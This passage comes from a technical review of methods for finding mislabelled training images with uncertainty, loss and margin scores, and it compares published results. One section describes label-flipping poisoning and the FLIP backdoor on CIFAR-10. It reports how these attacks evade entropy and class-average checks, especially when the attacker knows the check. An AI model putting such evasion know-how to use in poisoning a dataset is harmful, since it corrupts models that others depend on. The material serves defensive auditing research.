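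Dahme did not measure class uncertainty. A network that fitted the label frequencies would give a clear truck a probability of 0.74 for truck and 0.26 for car, an entropy of 0.58 nats, and would still classify it as a truck. The real network almost always predicted "car", so it did not fit these frequencies, and its confidence in that prediction is unknown.

If the auditor grouped recordings by predicted class, nearly all the trucks would count as cars and make up about 3% of the car group. Even if the network were completely undecided about each truck, with an uncertainty of 0.69 nats, the trucks would raise the average for cars by only 0.02. Grouping by observed label would be more likely to reveal the errors, because the 134 trucks that kept their label would still be together. But the auditor could easily attribute a high average to the small size of the class.

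Dahme notes that a table of per-class results would reveal the attack without any uncertainty estimate. The table needs labels the attacker hasn't changed, or at least enough correctly labelled trucks to show that the network rarely recognises them. Dahme also recommends cryptographic signatures on label files, which would expose later changes but not labels that were wrong before signing.

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) tested defences against FLIP, a subtler attack that also changes only labels. The trained network behaves almost normally except on images containing a particular pattern, which it assigns to the class the attacker chose. The attack changed 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels. In one version, 1,297 of these belonged to trucks, or 26% of the class, although only 3% of all labels were wrong. With a well-fitted network, random flips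 at that rate would make trucks stand out clearly. But FLIP selects which images to relabel, and the network trained for 200 epochs, so the uncertainty might not rise. Dey and Islam did not measure it.

They compared several signals that flag individual images. The table gives the results for the version that makes the network confuse dogs with cats. Each figure is the chance that an image with a flipped label looks more suspicious than one without. Guessing gives 0.50.

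| Signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Labels of the most similar images, using the poisoned network's features | 0.546 |
| Distance to each class's average, using the poisoned network's features | 0.511 |
| The poisoned network's loss | 0.757 |
| Labels of the most similar images, using a separate pretrained network's features | 0.967 |
| Distance to each class's average, using a separate pretrained network's features | 0.951 |

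The poisoned network's features were nearly useless because it had learned to fit the suspect labels. When Dey and Islam trained the same type of network on clean labels, the first check scored 0.995. The loss remained partly useful, but a filter based on it would have had to delete 29,393 correctly labelled images to catch 90% of the flipped labels. The signals that remained most useful compare each label with features from a network that was not trained on the dataset's labels. Class uncertainty normally comes from a network trained on the suspect labels, so it can fail in the same way.

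A good detection score did not guarantee a safe model. After Dey and Islam deleted the images that the class-average check ranked most suspicious and retrained, the attack still worked 25.7% of the time. Confident learning had a slightly better detection score on the same features, at 0.959, but the attack worked 67.3% of the time after it was used. When the attacker knew about the class-average check, that check found only 1.4% of the flips, while the similar-images check found 58.5% of them.

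Dey and Islam caution that the separate network already recognised CIFAR-10's classes very well before the audit. It may help much less on medical scans or satellite images, which it has not learned to tell apart. The same could well be true of hyperspectral images, on which Alcolea and Resano tested class uncertainty.

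## Can uncertainty pick out the wrong labels inside a suspect class?

Entropy can single out a suspect class, but sorting that class's images by entropy usually fails to put the mislabelled ones first, because the calculation leaves out the observed label. Scores that compare the model's prediction with the label find individual errors much better, and uncertainty then helps as an extra condition for choosing which images to check.

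### Ranking images by uncertainty alone

The most direct test is the federated learning study by Scott and colleagues, which covers 450 training runs of ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. In some runs, two to eight of the ten parties sharing the training had images with randomly flipped labels, and each wrong label stayed the same throughout training. In others, the same parties had correct labels but images with random noise added to the pixels.

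Each image received four uncertainty scores and a loss on its observed label. Ranking images by highest loss gives the same order as ranking them by lowest self-confidence.

They judged each score by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that it rates a mislabelled image as more suspicious than a correctly labelled one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two mislabelled images have losses of 1.6 and 0.3, and three correctly labelled ones have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. If we pair each mislabelled image with each correctly labelled one, the mislabelled image has the higher loss in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect ranking gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5.

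| Score | Uses the observed label | AUC on CIFAR-10 | AUC on SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance that the network learns to predict | No | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Expected entropy | No | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Variance between dropout passes | No | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mutual information | No | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Loss on the observed label | Yes | 0.85 | 0.95 |

The comparison is always between images held by the same party, so differences between parties can't distort it.

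The ties follow from the design. Scott and colleagues flipped randomly chosen labels and took the scores on images that each party had set aside for validation. If the network never trained on those images, its entropy for an image can't depend on whether that image's label was flipped, however much the flips raised entropy overall, so any score that ignores the label should get 0.5. People's mistakes cluster on unclear images, so entropy did better on the human labels that Kuan and Mueller tested.

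An AUC of 0.85 is also less impressive than it sounds when errors are rare. If 50 of 1,000 images are mislabelled, and the scores of the mislabelled and correctly labelled images follow bell curves of equal width, about 18 of the 50 most suspicious images would be errors at an AUC of 0.85, and about 30 at 0.95.

On the grainy images, expected entropy reached an AUC of 0.67 on CIFAR-10 and 0.66 on SVHN, slightly higher than the loss, which reached 0.64 on both. So sorting a suspect class by entropy tends to move its grainy images towards the top. But in this experiment the grainy images did not lower the network's accuracy, while the heaviest label flipping cut it from 69.7% to 31.1% on CIFAR-10.

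### Averaging over a party is different from averaging over a class

Scott and colleagues also averaged each score over all of a party's images and tested whether the parties with flipped labels ranked above the others. Expected entropy had an AUC of 0.63 on CIFAR-10 and 0.73 on SVHN. In control runs with no corruption, the same choice of parties gave AUCs between 0.36 and 0.67 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.45 and 0.66 on SVHN, purely because the parties held different mixes of classes. Only the SVHN result is outside its control range, by 0.07.

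This may not apply to class uncertainty, even though it is also a group average. A network can recognise a donkey and learn that donkeys often have the wrong label, but it can't recognise that an image belongs to party 7. All the parties share one network, so flipped labels in one party's data change the predictions for everybody's images, and there is little reason to expect the parties' averages to differ.

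The share of a party's labels that disagreed with the network's predictions was the score that worked for parties, with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.99. An auditor can calculate the same share for each folder of images.

### When all the wrong labels go to one class

Scott and colleagues warn that label flips to a single class might behave differently from the scattered flips they used. The example of classes A and B, where 200 of the 1,000 A images are labelled B, shows when they do.

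| Images | Number | Entropy (nats) | Self-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, labelled A | 800 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| A, labelled B | 200 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| B, labelled B | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |

Inside the "B" folder, entropy separates the wrong labels perfectly, because the 200 mislabelled images have 0.50 nats each and the other 1,000 have none. Over both folders together, its AUC is only 0.78, because the 800 correctly labelled images in "A" also have 0.50 nats. An auditor would probably open "A" first because its average entropy is higher, but every label in "A" is right, so sorting by entropy cannot help find errors there.

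If annotators also labelled 200 of the B images as A, every image has an entropy of 0.50 nats, so its AUC is 0.5 in each folder. Self-confidence still separates the wrong labels from the right ones, since it is 0.2 for all 400 wrong labels and 0.8 for all 1,600 right ones.

Self-confidence fails when most of a class has the same wrong label. If 600 of the 1,000 A images are labelled B, the model gives B a probability of 0.6 for every A image. The wrong labels then have a self-confidence of 0.6 and the right ones 0.4, so ranking the A images by self-confidence makes every right label look more suspect than every wrong one.

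### Confident learning, step by step

Low self-confidence needs a cut-off, and a single cut-off for all classes would be unfair to the classes that the network finds difficult. Confident learning, the method by Northcutt and colleagues, sets one for each class. The cut-off t_j is the average self-confidence of the examples with observed label j:

t_j = (1/number of examples with observed label j) × (sum of their self-confidences)

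In the example, all 800 images labelled A have a self-confidence of 0.8, so t_A is 0.80. Of the 1,200 images labelled B, 1,000 have a self-confidence of 1 and 200 have a self-confidence of 0.2, so t_B is (1,000 + 40)/1,200, or about 0.87.

The next step guesses each example's true class. A class qualifies if the example's probability for it is at least that class's cut-off. If several classes qualify, the one with the highest probability wins, and if none does, the method leaves the example out of the count. Each of the 200 mislabelled images has a probability of 0.8 for A, which meets t_A, and 0.2 for B, which is far below t_B. The method therefore counts them as A images with the label B. The counts for all combinations form a table called the confident joint:

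| Observed label | Probably A | Probably B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 0 |
| B | 200 | 1,000 |

All 200 errors are in one cell, so the table also shows which two classes were confused. Northcutt and colleagues then scale each row to add up to the number of examples with that label, which corrects for examples left out of the table, but the scaling changes nothing here.

One version of the method removes as many examples from each cell as it estimates are mislabelled, starting with those where the probability of the suggested class exceeds self-confidence by the most. That difference is 0.6 for the 200 mislabelled images and −1 for the real B images. The auditor removes the 200 and retrains the network on the rest. Since A has lost a fifth of its images, the remaining 800 each get a weight of 1.25 in the loss to restore A's original influence.

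The cut-offs matter most for classes with low probabilities. Suppose a rare class C has a t_C of 0.30, and an image labelled B has probabilities of 0.65 for B and 0.35 for C. The model's top choice agrees with the label, but confident learning counts the image as a probable C because 0.65 is below B's cut-off and 0.35 is above C's.

The 200 errors only just met the cut-off, and a real network's probabilities would vary. If they varied a little around 0.8, perhaps half of the mislabelled images would fall below 0.80, and the method would leave them out of the count. The "B" row would then hold 100 and 1,000, and scaling it to a total of 1,200 would give an estimate of 109 errors instead of 200.

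### Adding an entropy condition

Jakubik and colleagues changed confident learning by replacing the ordinary probabilities with averages over dropout passes and adding a condition based on the entropy threshold te_j, the average entropy for the observed label.

The first measure is the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of flagged examples whose labels are wrong and recall is the share of wrong labels that the method flags. The second is the network's accuracy on test images after retraining without the flagged images. The figures are averages over noise rates of 5%, 10% and 20%.

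| Dataset | F1, plain confident learning | F1, with dropout and entropy | Accuracy, nothing deleted | Accuracy after plain confident learning | Accuracy after the version with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.2% | 94.0% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 55.2% | 69.5% | 83.4% | 89.4% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.8% | 46.0% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 68.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 38.3% | 43.8% | 59.9% | 55.5% | 56.9% |

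Entropy accounts for only part of the improvement. On CIFAR-10, averaging the dropout passes raised F1 by 7.6 percentage points, and the entropy condition added another 6.7.

The low-entropy condition makes the method more selective. With 5% wrong labels in CIFAR-10, it raised precision from 34% to 56% and lowered recall from 92% to 86%. If the network's prediction disagrees with the label but has high entropy, the image may simply be hard to classify, so the label is more likely to be wrong when entropy is low. In the first stage of an audit, high average entropy makes a class suspect, but in the second, among images whose labels disagree with the prediction, low entropy is the stronger evidence of an error.

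Deleting every flagged image can do more harm than leaving the errors in, as happened on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of 100,000 photographs in 200 classes. With 5,000 wrong labels, the version with entropy flagged 23,174 images, more than 19,000 of which were correctly labelled. Having a person check the flagged images instead would have taken time but lost no training data.

### Giving entropy a sign

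Li and colleagues, in their study of medical images, found that entropy could not separate a mislabelled photograph of a mole from a correctly labelled one that was hard to classify. The two images' entropies followed almost the same curve during training. Their remedy is to give entropy a sign:

signed entropy = H(p) if the model's predicted class matches the observed label, and −H(p) if it doesn't

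The method adds up each image's signed entropies from all passes through the training data. An easy image with the right label has a positive total. A hard image with the right label may have a negative total while the network still misclassifies it, but the total later turns positive. The total for a mislabelled image tends to stay negative, so the images with the lowest totals are the most suspicious.

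The method sets a cut-off by adding an extra, meaningless class and moving a random selection of images into it before training. With K real classes, it moves one image in K + 1, which is about 1,250 of the 10,015 images in the skin dataset. Those images are certainly mislabelled, so their average total serves as the cut-off for all the other images.

The table gives F1 scores at a noise rate of 10%, with wrong labels mostly going to classes that a classifier confuses.

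| Dataset | Entropy without the sign, summed over training | Signed entropy, last pass only | Signed entropy, summed over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 35% | 36% | 48% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 43% | 39% | 47% |
| Prostate tissue | 52% | 42% | 73% |

Neither the sign nor the sum is enough by itself. At a noise rate of 50%, the unsigned version had an F1 between 61% and 66%. Flagging every image in the dataset would do better, with a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%.

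Signed entropy also did well on real mistakes. On chest X-rays whose labels came from written reports, judged against the majority vote of five radiologists, it had an F1 of 84%, compared with 80% for the next best method and 69% for confident learning. On human labels for CIFAR-100, it scored 81% and confident learning 68%.

The formula can rate an image as less suspicious when the evidence against its label is stronger. If the network gives a probability of 0.99 to a class other than the label, the signed entropy is −0.06. If it gives 0.55 to the other class and 0.45 to the label, the signed entropy is −0.69, which looks far more suspicious. Summing over training helps because mislabelled images usually keep a fairly high entropy for a long time. But if the network contradicted an image's label with near certainty from early on, the total could be close to 0 and the cut-off could miss the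 image.

### Flagging confident disagreement

In *ARA*, Rączkowska, Możejko and colleagues (2019) proposed using uncertainty about both classes and individual images on a dataset of bowel cancer microscope images. Pathologists would annotate more examples of the most uncertain classes and check the labels of images that the network misclassifies with low entropy. The dataset has 5,000 small tiles in eight classes. Label errors are likely because an annotator labels a large region as one type of tissue, and some tiles cut from it may show another.

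The method needs a guess at the percentage of wrong labels, p. Within each class, it flags the images that the network misclassifies and whose entropy is below the class's p-th percentile. To test it, Rączkowska and colleagues assigned a random wrong class to some of the training images, from 0.1% of them to 80% or more. They report a "sensitivity" of 100% when they mislabelled up to 1% of the images, and never below 88.8%.

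The paper defines sensitivity as the share of flagged images that are mislabelled, which is precision, although sensitivity normally means recall. It defines specificity as the share of unflagged images with correct labels. It does not report how many of the errors the method found.

The method probably found few of the mislabelled images. Random flips leave these images with about the same entropies as the others, so only about p% of them should fall below the p-th percentile. At a noise rate of 5%, that would be one error in 20. The reported specificity also suggests this. With 20% wrong labels, flagging nothing would leave a set that was 80% correct, and the reported figure drops below 80% at a noise rate of around 20%.

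The method is therefore a poor way to clean a dataset, though it works well for checking a suspicion that a class contains wrong labels. A few images whose labels are almost certainly wrong may be enough to convince an auditor that the class needs attention.

### How the methods compare with simpler scores

Pickler and colleagues compared more than 20 ways of ranking images, all of which use the observed label. They assume that an expert checks as many images as there are wrong labels, starting with the most suspicious, and corrects every error among them. They score each ranking by the share of errors that remains. With a noise rate of 20%, random checking would leave 80% of the errors.

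| Dataset and noise | Loss at the end of training | Four versions of confident learning | Margin of averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric flipping | 9% | 9–24% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% pair flipping | 13% | 23–33% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10, 9% human errors | 34% | 30–52% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% human errors | 16% | 17–28% | 13% |
| Clothing1M (photographs of clothes), 38% real errors | 32% | 33–42% | 28% |
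| Food-101N (photographs of dishes), 19% real errors | 44% | 44–66% | 35% |

The last column shows the method that did best overall in the benchmark, though not on every dataset. It uses probabilities averaged over training. The margin is the logarithm of the ratio between the highest probability for any other class and the probability for the observed label. The margin still left fewer errors when Pickler and colleagues let each version choose how many images to flag. That comparison may be fairer to confident learning than a fixed number of checks, because confident learning produces a list of flagged images more naturally than a ranking.

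The margin improves on self-confidence for much the same reason that the entropy condition improves confident learning. Suppose two images each have a self-confidence of 0.2. For one, the network gives the remaining 0.8 to a single other class, so the margin is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. For the other, it gives 0.2 to each of four other classes, so the margin is 0. Self-confidence ranks the two equally, although the network gives another class a higher probability only for the first. Most mislabelled images are like the first under pair flipping, which is where the margin's lead over the loss is large.

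Jakubik and colleagues compared their method with the version of confident learning that removes examples by estimated noise rate. This is a fairly weak baseline. In Pickler and colleagues' benchmark, it left 24% of the errors in CIFAR-10 with pair flipping, compared with 13% for the plain loss. Li and colleagues compared signed entropy with stronger methods, including one that averages the margin itself over training. Signed entropy beat that method by 1 to 12 points of F1 when the wrong labels went to easily confused classes. Neither study includes the other's best method, so it is unclear whether signed entropy or the margin of averaged probabilities is better.

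Under pair flipping, held-out predictions ranked single images worse than predictions from networks trained on those images, although held-out predictions are the safer choice for a class average. The margin at the end of training left 12% of the errors when the network had trained on the images and 29% when it had not. Pickler and colleagues suggest this is because each network in cross-validation learns from less data, and because scores from different networks may not be comparable. It may also be because networks that fit every label tend to repeat the label frequencies on new images, as Nakkiran and Bansal found with dogs and cats. Such a network would predict B for some correctly labelled A images and would agree with some of the wrong labels by chance.

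One class in Clothing1M has 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, and most of the methods did no better on it than picking images at random. Comparing predictions with labels relies on the network having learned what the class looks like, which is unlikely when nearly nine in ten labels are wrong.

Kröber and colleagues tested three methods, including confident learning, on satellite and aerial images with noise rates from 10% to 70%, and found precision and recall between 0.4 and 1. In the hardest case, 70% of the labels were wrong and the errors went to only a few classes. They call an F1 of at least 0.5 decent for this case, but flagging every image would have given an F1 of 0.82. In such cases, deleting the flagged images did not always lower the noise rate of the remaining data.

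### An order of work

The margin can rank a whole dataset at once, so finding a suspect class first is optional. Starting with the class makes sense when the dataset is too large to work through the ranking, or when the auditor wants to know which categories annotators confuse. None of these studies tested whether starting with the class finds more errors for the same effort.

The auditor uses held-out predictions to rank the classes by average expected entropy, then uses the average probabilities to find the partner of the highest-ranked class. In the example, A ranks first and its partner is B. The auditor can then check what share of the labels in each folder the network contradicts. It contradicts 17% of the labels in the "B" folder and 0% in the "A" folder, so the errors are in "B".

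The auditor should then rank the images in both folders by margin, preferably using probabilities averaged over a network's training on the full dataset. Getting these probabilities takes one more training run if the predictions for the class average came from networks that saw only part of the data. Among images with similar margins, those with low entropy should go first.

Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022), in *Annotation Error Detection*, distinguish methods that mark each label as right or wrong from methods that only score it. Confident learning marks labels, so the auditor can stop after checking the ones marked wrong. A margin is only a score, so the auditor has to decide how many of the ranked labels to check. One way is to relabel in batches of 50 and stop when a batch contains hardly more errors than a random sample from the same folders.

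A person should do the relabelling, ideally without seeing the old label, which could influence the decision. Some images will have more than one defensible label. For these, Klie and colleagues suggest options such as removing the images, rewriting the annotation guidelines, or recording a spread of labels instead of a single one.

The last step is to retrain on the corrected labels and recalculate the class averages. Suppose the auditor checks 200 images from the two folders and misses 23% of the errors, as the margin did on the cleaner set of human labels for CIFAR-10. About 46 of the A images would still be labelled B, a noise rate of 4.6%, and A's uncertainty should fall from 0.50 to about 0.19 nats. If it stays near 0.50, something other than those labels is making the class uncertain.
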